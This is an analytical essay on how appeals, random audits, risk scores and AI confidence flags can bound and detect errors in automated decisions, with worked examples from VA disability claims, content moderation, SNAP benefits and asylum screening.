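A change in the overturn rate is hard to interpret, as the rise in cases sent back at VA shows. In December 2021, VA introduced Automated Decision Support, software that collects a veteran's medical records, summarizes them and checks whether the file is complete. A person then decides the claim. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, the share of decisions that higher-level reviewers sent back rose from 23% to 35%. Recorded mistakes in gathering evidence rose from 66,000 to more than 329,000.

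VA denies that the software causes errors. It says reviewers find more mistakes because veterans now contest four times as many denials this way as in 2020. This could explain most of the rise in the number of mistakes, but more reviews don't by themselves raise the share of cases sent back. That share may have risen because the software misses records, as some VA employees have complained. It may also have risen because veterans with stronger cases now ask for reviews, or because reviewers have become more willing to disagree, which is how Hennings interprets a similar rise in successful reviews. VA's figures don't show whether the software is at fault, because they don't separate software mistakes from human ones and cover only decisions that veterans contest.

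The 94% accuracy figure comes from a sample of approvals and denials, with each medical condition scored separately. If a claim covers five conditions and VA has an independent 94% chance of getting each one right, it gets the whole claim right only 73% of the time.

### Reversals as a minimum count of errors

Reversals can set only a lower limit on the error rate. In the benefits example, at least 4% of the refusals were wrong, no matter how many of the 27,000 uncontested ones were too. Agarwal and colleagues use this idea to test whether a platform has kept a promise about its accuracy.

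Let D be the number of posts the platform removed and R the number of those removals that it reversed on appeal. Some reversals are not genuine admissions of error, because the user supplied new evidence, for example, or the platform restored the post as a goodwill gesture. If ε (epsilon) is the share of such reversals, then:

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε)R

Suppose the platform has declared an error budget b, the largest share of removals it will allow to be wrong. It has exceeded the budget if:

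(1 − ε)R / D > b

In their illustration, a platform with a 3% budget removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. If all the reversals are genuine, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The budget allows 30,000 errors, so the platform has kept its promise only if ε is at least

1 − 30,000/47,000 = 36.2%

To defend its record, the platform would have to argue that more than a third of the appeals it granted did not involve real errors.

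Appeals data give a minimum for the first tier's errors that holds even though the people who appeal are not typical, which is the usual objection to such data. If fewer wronged users appeal, the minimum is lower but still true. An overseer also doesn't have to wait for every appeal. If all the reversals are genuine, the platform uses up its budget after 30,000 of them, or 64% of the eventual total. A worse system heading for 150,000 reversals would use it up after 20% of them.

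The records have to match, though. If the platform counts January's removals, it must count every reversal of those removals, whenever it happens, rather than the reversals made in January. The second tier must also have applied the same rules to the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues expect mismatched records to be the most common reason for an apparent breach, so an overseer should check for them first.

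The same reasoning suggests that at least 9% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 were wrong, if every reversal corrected a wrong denial. The true minimum is lower because some reversals involved missing paperwork.

User reports can similarly provide a minimum count of the rule-breaking posts that the software missed. If the software correctly removed one million posts, and the platform later removed another 140,000 after users reported them, the software caught at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%, of the posts that broke the rules. This limit holds only if the million includes every rule-breaking post that the platform's other systems removed.

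### When there is no breach

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, did not try the test on any platform's records. They stress that the test can show a platform missed its error target but never that it met one. If a platform with a 3% target reverses 1% of its removals, its true error rate could be 1% or 20%.

In Robodebt, an extreme example, 794,000 debts were false, but counting the tribunal's rulings against income averaging would have given a minimum error rate of no more than about 0.05% for those debts.

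If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals cannot exceed a 3% budget, so a breach is impossible. Agarwal and colleagues want operators to label such results "uninformative" instead of presenting them as a clean record. An operator can also avoid a breach by granting fewer appeals, though this does not correct any errors.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals comes close to this situation. Its accuracy goal for fiscal year 2022 was 92%, which allows errors in up to 8% of decisions. Hennings reports that veterans take 8% to 9% of the Board's decisions to court. If the court sends back 80% of those, that is about 7% of all Board decisions, which is within the 8% limit. Even if the court had sent back every decision it received, the total would barely have exceeded that limit.

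### Combining audits with appeals

Auditors can examine decisions that nobody appealed, and their findings can be compared with the number of reversals. If an audit puts the error rate at no more than 1.5%, at most 15,000 of one million removals would be wrongful, so 20,000 correct reversals would contradict the audit.

A contradiction like this shows that the audit or the records are faulty, but not whether the system is getting worse. If the error rate rises to 5% and the auditors measure it correctly, their upper limit rises too, and there is no contradiction. Agarwal and colleagues say they first built a check of this kind, then realized it did not work.

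Another idea comes from wildlife biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in a second catch. The equivalent for errors is:

total errors ≈ (errors found by audit × errors found by appeals) / errors found by both

The formula assumes that errors found through appeals are no more likely than other errors to be found by audits. Agarwal and colleagues reject it because an obvious mistake is more likely both to prompt an appeal and to be noticed by an auditor.

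Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 errors in the running example are obvious and 3,000 are subtle. Auditors recheck a random tenth of all decisions and recognize 90% of the obvious errors they see, but only 20% of the subtle ones. They find 180 obvious errors and 60 subtle ones. Successful appeals correct half of the obvious errors and 5% of the subtle ones, or 1,150 in total. About 93 errors turn up in both groups, so the estimate is

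240 × 1,150 / 93 ≈ 3,000

The estimate misses 2,000 of the 5,000 errors. It would have been right if the auditors had recognized all 500 errors in their sample, but then they could have multiplied 500 by ten and ignored the appeals.

The overlap is also often too small to give a reliable estimate. If auditors recheck only 1,000 decisions, they will find about 24 errors, of which about nine will also have led to successful appeals. By chance, the overlap could instead be six, which would raise the estimate to 4,600, or twelve, which would lower it to 2,300.

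### A misreading that everyone shares

All these methods fail if the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors share an error. Suppose the tax-refund mistake in the running example comes from the office's own manual. The 3,000 people it affects lose their appeals, and auditors mark their refusals as correct. The office can then report an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 5%, and comparing the audit with the appeals will not reveal the difference.

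The experiments in the previous section suggest that an AI reviewer or auditor may share the error even without the manual. Agarwal and colleagues add that developers can cause a similar problem by tuning a system on the cases that auditors use to test it. They recommend using varied evaluators and regularly replacing the test cases, but they don't expect this to remove every shared error.

### Random quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

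The Board of Veterans' Appeals offers unusually good evidence about an agency that audits itself. The Board is normally a second tier, but here its judges count as the first tier and the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims as the second.

*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examines a program in which the Board randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft opinions for review by full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The program was meant to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of cases the court sent back. David Ames, one of the researchers, had previously run the office that carried out the reviews.

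Because the Board chose the drafts at random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have differed only in the review. The researchers compared them using internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals told Congress and the public for more than a decade that its decisions were 91% to 95% accurate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). It reported 94% accuracy for 2018, when it decided 62% more cases than the year before.

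SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion piece by two of the researchers, reports that the attorneys found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. The court also reversed or sent back three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the attorneys had judged free of error. The three-quarters figure covers only decisions that veterans chose to appeal, so it doesn't apply to everything the attorneys approved. But the one-sixth figure compares two verdicts on the same decisions, so it can't be the result of who appealed. The attorneys were either using a more lenient standard than the court or missing many errors.

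### Why the reviews changed so little

Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the program was probably ineffective by design, because its two aims conflicted. Every error the attorneys recorded helped a judge correct a draft but also lowered the accuracy rate the Board reported. According to Stanford News, such performance measures affect an agency's funding. Ames said the attorneys had spent their time producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

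A lenient standard also limits how many appeals a review can prevent. Suppose the attorneys flag 60 of 1,000 drafts and the judges correct all 60. If veterans would have appealed 8% of the drafts, whether flagged or not, only about 5 of the 80 appeals would have concerned a flagged draft, so even perfect corrections could have prevented only those 5.

The Board has argued that the number of cases the court sends back is a poor measure of quality. Many come back because the veteran's lawyer and VA's lawyers agree to it, without a judge examining the case, and sometimes the law has changed since the Board's decision. However, court officials told GAO that these agreements generally involve an admission of a factual or legal error, or a need for more information. Reducing the number of returned cases was also one of the program's goals. The study is strong evidence that the program failed to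 meet that goal, but weaker evidence that it never helped a veteran get the right result.

A company that audits its own AI system has a similar conflict of interest if it decides what counts as an error and then advertises the accuracy rate.

### What GAO found, and how the Board responded

GAO's November 2023 testimony showed that several of these problems remained. In fiscal year 2022, the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. They looked only for mistakes the Board considered "undebatable", and could send feedback to a judge only if their chief and most of the team agreed there was an error.

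One official calculated the rate, and nobody checked the calculation. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined. When it reconstructed the data from old memos and emails, the results did not match the rates it had given GAO. Judges could ignore the attorneys' corrections, and the Board did not track whether they did. Curda estimated that up to 2,220 decisions with errors might have gone out to veterans that year.

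GAO made four recommendations to the Board. The Board agreed to monitor corrections, and agreed in principle to write down its procedures and study the causes of common errors. It refused to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, because it thought pressure for consistency would threaten their independence. GAO replied that such a study could reveal shared misunderstandings of the law without forcing judges to agree.

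By July 2025 the Board had carried out two of the recommendations, according to the updated page for GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). A second official now certifies the calculation, and judges must state whether they will correct an error. The recommendations to study causes and consistency remained open. The Board also renamed its "accuracy rate" the "quality assurance rate", a fairer name because the figure leaves out debatable mistakes.

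### What an operator should publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish figures on the accuracy of their automated removals and explain how they calculated them. The figures must include precision (the share of removals that were correct) and recall (the share of violating posts that the system removed). But Agarwal and colleagues point out that platforms don't have to set a target in advance, so there is no commitment to check the figures against.

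The law also doesn't define "accuracy", so a platform could report the share of its decisions that it did not overturn. If it reversed 47,000 of one million removals, its accuracy would be 95.3%. If it had rejected half of those successful appeals, its accuracy would have been 97.7%, even though the original removal decisions were the same.

Agarwal and colleagues propose that, for each group of decisions, an operator should publish:

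- the policy area, market, language, product, type of enforcement and period that the group covers;
- the number of decisions, and how many of them people could appeal;
- the number of those same decisions that it later reversed, and the number of confirmed misses;
- its target error rate, when it set the target, and confirmation that it did so independently of the reversals;
- whether each accuracy figure comes from a random sample, from complaints or from the operator's own assertion;
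- the share of reversals and confirmed misses that it assumes were not genuine errors, and how large that share would have to be to undo a finding;
- the point at which it considers the test uninformative, and the result.

Agarwal and colleagues believe that platforms already have most of these numbers and would mainly need to add the target. Because operators might choose targets they are sure to meet, Agarwal and colleagues would require each company to publish the target it uses internally.

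Outsiders also need to know exactly what the auditors count as an error. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) recommends this disclosure for government agencies. A veteran who reads that the Board is 92% accurate has no reason to suspect that the figure leaves out debatable mistakes.

Even all of this would not expose a rule that everyone at the company misreads. To find one, independent reviewers would have to examine a random sample of actual cases, including unappealed cases and failed appeals. They would need the original evidence and the governing rules, and they should reach their own verdicts before seeing the company's manual.

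## How should a fixed amount of review be divided?

Reviewing a random case that nobody appealed takes time that could have gone to an appeal. In the running example, reviewing an appeal leads to 0.36 corrections on average (a 40% hit rate times a 90% correction rate), while reviewing a random case leads to 0.045, an eighth as many. If a review could correct only the case being reviewed, the second tier should hear only appeals. But a random check can also uncover a fault that affects thousands of other people, and some errors never come up on appeal.

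Even for single cases, the chance of an error is not enough to set priorities. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can correct the error, how much it matters and how much effort the review takes. Suppose one refusal has a 60% chance of being wrong but depends on a rule that the reviewer tends to misread too, so she would correct an error only one time in ten. Another has a 20% chance of being wrong, and she would correct an error nine times in ten. Reviewing the first would produce 0.06 corrections on average, and reviewing the second would produce 0.18. In the paper's own test, however, when there was time to review 20% of an AI's answers, ranking by risk alone left people exposed to about as many wrong answers as the fuller ranking did.

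### What each method finds and misses

| How cases reach the reviewer | Errors it brings in | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Refusals that people recognize as wrong and manage to contest | Wrongful approvals, and refusals that people accept |
| Random audit | Every kind, in proportion to how common it is | Most individual errors, and rare faults |
| Statistical risk score | Errors in the kinds of case that went wrong before | New faults, and errors in cases that look ordinary |
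| AI flags | Specific discrepancies in the file | Missing information, and anything the AI misreads |
| Referral by an unsure first tier | Close calls | Confident errors |

Referral takes little extra work if the software already produces a confidence score, but it can miss confident errors, which can be common. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on legal cases and recorded their confidence on a ten-point scale. Wrong answers with a confidence of nine or more made up 31.7% of all cases for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT running GPT-5.2.

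Referring more cases catches more errors, but the extra reviews may be poorly targeted. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), the models Opus and GPT-5.5 referred 41% to 49% of cases, which caught about 68% of the errors they would have made. Combining their confidence with other signals raised the share of errors caught to about 87%, but reviewers had to check 79% of all cases. A random 79% of cases would have included about 79% of the errors, so using these signals to choose cases added only about 8 percentage points.

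Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine referral with random checks. An expert reviews every decision below a confidence threshold, plus a small random share, γ, of the decisions above it. The threshold then moves according to what the expert finds. Suppose the overseer will let α = 10% of errors escape review, and γ is 5%. Each error that turns up in a spot check stands for about 20 confident errors, nearly all of them unseen, so it raises the threshold by a large step:

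η × (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 17η

Here η sets the step size. An error below the threshold, which the expert was certain to see, lowers the threshold by only 0.1η. The two kinds of step balance when 10% of errors escape. This works even if the confidence scores are poor, although the expert then has to review more cases. In tests on safety screening, interview coding and data labeling, the share of errors that escaped was usually close to the target. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) obtains a similar long-run guarantee for AI labels of cell types. That guarantee also relies on choosing cases at random, so it holds even as the work changes.

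The method assumes that the expert is always right. If she makes the same mistake as the software, she records no error and the threshold does not change. The method also fixes the share of errors that escape and lets the workload vary, but a second tier with 4,000 reviews has a fixed workload. If the confidence scores contained no information, limiting escapes to 10% of errors would require reviewing 90,000 of the 100,000 decisions.

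Scores that target a specific problem can make review very efficient, up to a point. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by how much bias appeared to have affected them. Reviewing the top 1% found half of the harmed candidates, and reviewing the top 5% found 55%, compared with 6% for a random 5%. Reviewing the next 4% after the top 1% therefore found only about another 5% of the harmed candidates, hardly better than chance. An overseer with that ranking should follow it for the first 1% of decisions and then consider allocating the remaining reviews differently.

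Reviewing random cases is also the only way to tell whether errors are becoming more common, because the error rate among targeted cases can change whenever the targeting does. For this reason, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes testing whether researchers still understand AI-produced work, recommends choosing some audits at random or by stratified sampling.

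### Risk scores and AI flags for food benefits

From October 2027, US states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP food benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits. Chohlas-Wood simulated how states could get below 6% by checking cases before paying benefits.

His data come from the random audits that states must carry out, which record where each error occurred in a case and what caused it. He trained a risk model on fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 2024. He simulated an AI tool instead of running a real one. He took the errors the auditors had recorded and removed those that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. He gave each remaining error an 80% chance of being flagged, then added enough false flags that 80% of all flags marked real errors.

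He compared three strategies. With risk scores alone, reviewers start with the households most likely to have an error and search chosen parts of each file. With flags alone, reviewers check only the flagged discrepancies. With both, reviewers check the flags first, in order of household risk, then do ordinary searches of households without flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined strategy brought 26 below that threshold, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. In the 25 jurisdictions where both risk scores alone and the combined strategy could get below 6%, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. California could get below 6% quickly with flags alone, but in Massachusetts reviewers ran out of errors that the AI could detect while the rate was still too high.

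Much of the sevenfold difference follows from the assumptions about a single check. The model assumes that 80% of flags are real and that 80% of those lead to a correction, so a five-minute check yields 0.64 corrections, or 7.7 an hour. If there is one error to find, a ten-minute search yields at most 0.5 corrections, or 3 an hour, even when reviewers always search the right part of the right file. The ratio falls considerably when the assumptions change.

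| Assumption | Cost of risk scores alone, relative to the combined strategy |
|---|---|
| Main assumptions | about 7 |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes | 4.2 |
| An ordinary search takes 5 minutes | 3.5 |
| Risk scores identify exactly which cases contain errors | 3.0 |
| An ordinary search succeeds 80% of the time | 2.8 |

The combined strategy remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under every assumption that Chohlas-Wood tried. This is a good reason to test such a tool, but we won't know the size of the saving until somebody measures how well a real one performs. The simulation covers only payments to households that receive benefits, so it doesn't show how many people the tool would protect from a wrongful refusal.

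### When the tool's misses have a common cause

The simulated tool misses 20% of detectable errors, and each miss is independent of the others. Suppose instead that it always flagged four of five equally common types of error and never flagged the fifth. It would still flag 80% of detectable errors on average. But the flags would help little in a state where most errors were of the fifth type, and a median across 25 jurisdictions might not reveal the problem.

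Repeated misses within a single household might help slightly. If a household has two detectable errors and the tool judges each independently, there is a 32% chance that it flags exactly one. Reviewers using the combined strategy then check the flag and search no further, so the second error remains. If both errors come from the same misread pay stub, the tool flags both or neither. If it flags neither and raises no false flag, the household stays in line for an ordinary search.

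Errors that both the tool and reviewers tend to miss would do more harm. The simulation assumes that an ordinary search has the same 50% chance of success whether or not the tool has missed the error. But errors that a tool misses may also be hard for people to see. If reviewers corrected only 20% of them, each correction would take two and a half times as many searches. The harm would be greatest in states like Massachusetts, which need a lot of ordinary searching to reach the target.

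A state could check for both problems before relying on such a tool. The random audits include new interviews with recipients and new evidence, so they can find errors that neither the tool nor a hurried reviewer would notice. If the state ran the tool on the audited files and sorted the errors it missed by cause, it could see any type of error that the tool never flags.

### Sending unusual decisions to review

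Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, propose sending the second tier the decisions that a court would not normally have made. A model learns from the court's past decisions to predict the outcome of each case. It ignores anything that should not matter, such as which judge heard the case, the time of day or whether the judge's football team had won. Its prediction is then an estimate of the share of judges who would grant the claim. Laqueur and Copus calculate a "degree of error" for each decision:

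degree of error = |decision − predicted chance of a grant|

The decision counts as 1 if the judge grants the asylum claim and 0 if she refuses it. If the model gives a claim a 95% chance of being granted and the judge refuses it, the score is 0.95 and the case goes near the top of the list for review. If she grants it, the score is 0.05. A claim that would divide the judges evenly scores 0.5 whatever the judge decides.

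In this proposal, an error is a decision that most of the court's judges would reject. The method therefore suits mistakes that vary from one judge to another, such as those caused by harshness, carelessness or a bad mood. If ninety of an office's hundred caseworkers would grant a typical claim involving a tax refund and ten would refuse it, each refusal scores 0.9.

Now suppose the office replaces all of them with software that refuses every such claim. A model trained on the software's decisions predicts no chance of a grant, so all 3,000 wrongful refusals score 0 and go to the bottom of the list. If a caseworker overrode the software and correctly granted one of these claims, her decision would be the outlier.

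Laqueur and Copus recommend training the model on first-tier decisions even when other judges hear the appeals, because there are more of these decisions and they match the cases that need screening. They say screening matters less if the two tiers disagree systematically, since almost any appeal is then likely to succeed. That helps only people who appeal, and only if the second tier has time to hear them.

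For an automated first tier, the predictions must come from another source, such as caseworkers' decisions from before automation or a sample of new cases that people decide without seeing the software's answer. A high score would then show where the software departs from human practice. Some of these departures would be improvements. Old decisions also stop being a useful comparison once the rules change.

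Asking one model the same question repeatedly has the same weakness as looking for outliers among its decisions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 16 answers to each trivia or science question that a model got wrong, and separated the errors it repeated every time from those that varied. A detector based on disagreement among the answers scored a varying error as more suspicious than a correct answer 82% to 92% of the time. For repeated errors, it did so 36% to 54% of the time, no better than chance. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

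A second model did help the detectors. In cases where a Qwen model repeated an error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Other researchers found much more overlap on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because open questions have many more possible wrong answers. These models are all old now, and a yes-or-no benefits decision has only one possible wrong answer.

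### Dividing audits among different areas

An overseer who sets aside some reviews for audits must also decide how many to assign to each area, such as each type of benefit. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method for this kind of problem, TRD-UCB. It divides human checks among tasks to estimate an average for each task, such as an error rate, as accurately as possible. It is not designed to correct individual cases.

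The ideal number of checks for a task is proportional to

√(wA/c)

where w is the task's importance, c is the cost of a check, and A is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. Suppose 400 audits have to cover two equally important areas with error rates of 5% and 50%, and no AI prediction helps. Then A is p(1 − p), where p is the error rate, which gives 0.0475 and 0.25. The first area should get 121 audits and the second 279.

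Nobody knows A in advance, so TRD-UCB estimates it as results come in. It gives extra weight to tasks with few checks so far, because a task can look easy after a few similar answers.

In simulations with 100 tasks, the method needed 18% to 23% fewer checks than an equal division to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey of 68 questions, with answers from more than 2,000 people and predictions from GPT-4.1-mini, it needed only 2.5% to 4.5% fewer, and only when at least 2,000 checks were available. Below about 1,650 checks, or 24 per question, an equal division was more accurate. The main problem was yes-or-no questions whose early answers happened to be alike, because the method then moved on to other questions while its estimate was still poor. An overseer with 400 audits and 20 areas has only 20 audits for each, so an equal division is probably the safer choice.

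TRD-UCB works for measuring error rates, but it would be a bad way to choose whose decisions to correct. In an area where the software is always wrong, the audit results don't vary, so the method would soon send most of its checks elsewhere. A few cases are enough to reveal the problem, but most of the wrong decisions there would go unreviewed.

### Checking only part of each case

Reviewers can also cover more cases in the same time by judging only some aspects of each one. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) call this human dispatching in *When Should Humans Step In?*. An AI scores every aspect, and a rule selects the few that a person should also judge. An aspect is worth a person's time if human judgments of it vary in ways that the AI's score doesn't predict, and if that variation affects the outcome. For example, a person can add much more when the AI gives every case the same score than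 when it scores every case one point too high, since subtracting a point fixes the latter.

The test used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. It predicted each paper's average reviewer score, on a scale of 1 to 10, from judgments of ten aspects such as originality and clarity. Predictions based on GPT-5-mini's judgments alone were off by about 0.70 points on average, and those based on human judgments of all ten aspects were off by about 0.48. For each of three AI models, adding human judgments of three well-chosen aspects to the AI's judgments brought the error to within 0.013 points of the error with all ten human judgments. When two or three aspects were chosen at random, the error was 0.08 to 0.17 points larger than with the best rules for choosing them.

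The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper (the evidence for its claims, its originality and its significance), so a fixed checklist would have done just as well. The results are probably optimistic, because no reviewers took part. Instead, a language model extracted the "human" judgments from old reviews, which also supplied the scores to be predicted. It is also unclear how much time the method would save, since someone who judges three aspects of a paper still has to read it.

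If nobody checks an aspect, AI errors in it go uncorrected and repeat across cases. Tan, Sagan and colleagues therefore recommend full human reviews of a random share of cases. They also advise organizations to decide in advance which aspects people will always judge. The selection rule never chose ethics, because only 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed it and an aspect that rarely varies appears unimportant. Always including ethics required one more human judgment per paper and barely affected accuracy. A benefits office could similarly require a person to check any rule that can stop a payment entirely, even if the rule rarely applies.

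### Dividing the 4,000 reviews

In the running example, a faulty rule about tax refunds causes 3,000 of the 5,000 errors. If the second tier uses all 4,000 reviews on appeals, it corrects 1,440 errors. If it uses 3,600 on appeals and 400 on a random audit, the appeals correct 1,296 errors and the audit includes about 12 cases affected by the faulty rule.

Suppose the auditors recognize the pattern, and the developers repair the rule and rerun the old cases. All 3,000 people then get the right decision. Of the 1,296 errors corrected on appeal, 40%, or 518, have nothing to do with the rule. The total is therefore

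3,000 + 518 = 3,518

This calculation assumes that the rule causes the same share of appealed errors as of all errors, that the repair is correct, and that nobody would have found the fault without the audit. It leaves out the few errors that auditors correct directly and any time the repair saves.

The assumption that only the audit would find the fault is doubtful. If 12 cases are enough for an auditor to see the pattern, the 960 cases among 4,000 appeals should be enough for the appeals staff, as long as someone records why each decision was wrong. The table shows how the totals depend on this and other assumptions.

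| Situation | Corrected with 4,000 appeals | Corrected with 3,600 appeals and 400 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the audit exposes the rule | 1,440 | 3,518 |
| Appeals expose the rule anyway | 3,576 | 3,518 |
| Nobody repairs the rule | 1,440 | 1,296 |
| Reviewers and auditors share the misreading | 576 | 518 |
| People affected by the rule never appeal | 758 | 3,682 |

If appeals expose the rule anyway, the audit results in 58 fewer corrections. It also does so if the reviewers and auditors misread the rule in the same way as the software, because they then uphold all 3,000 refusals, whether the cases come from appeals or the audit.

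Random selection matters most when the people affected by the rule don't appeal. Without their cases, the hit rate on appeal falls from 40% to 21%, and 4,000 appeals correct only 758 errors. Recording the reasons for reversal would not reveal the rule, because no reversal would involve it.

An overseer who doesn't know whether the audit will lead to a repair can still work out when it is worth doing. The audit adds 2,078 corrections if it leads to a repair that would not otherwise happen, and loses 144 if it leads to nothing. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a repair is above about 6.5%. That threshold is low, but an agency can still fall below it. Years of random reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals had no appreciable effect on how many cases the court sent back.

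The best size for the audit depends on how rare the faults are. If a fault affects 100 decisions, even an audit of 400 cases would include any of them only a third of the time. Auditing only refusals would raise the expected number of tax-refund cases in the audit from 12 to 40, but it would never find a wrongful approval.

### The people who asked for a hearing

The 400 audits replace reviews that 400 people had asked for. About 160 of those people have a good case, and 144 would have won. It seems unfair to turn people away and spend the time on others who never complained, most of whom received the right decision.

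If the audit leads to a repair, 86 of the 144 still get the right decision, because the faulty rule caused their refusal. The other 58 lose the correction an appeal would have given them, while 2,136 people whom appeals would not have helped get the benefit they were due. If no repair follows, all 144 lose their correction, and the only gain is a better estimate of the error rate.

Giving priority to everyone who asks also favors people who can ask. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the 58 did what the office told them to do and had good cases.

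Laqueur and Copus argue that any screening gives people less than a full hearing, so an algorithm that ranks appeals raises no greater due process problem than a fee or a quick look by court staff. Their argument supports choosing among appeals more than it supports setting appeals aside to review cases that nobody contested. Where the law guarantees everyone a hearing, the office cannot turn appellants away, so the audits would lengthen the queue by 400 cases, or more than five weeks of work.

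The simplest answer is to pay for the audits separately. They would cost $400,000 at $1,000 a review, while the 3,000 people refused under the faulty rule are owed $15 million.

If the office cannot get more money, it can drop the 400 weakest appeals instead of a random 400. If a quick look identified 400 appeals that each had a 10% chance of being justified, dropping them would lose 36 corrections instead of 144. The office should not pick them using an outlier score trained on the software's own decisions, because that score would rank the tax-refund cases last.
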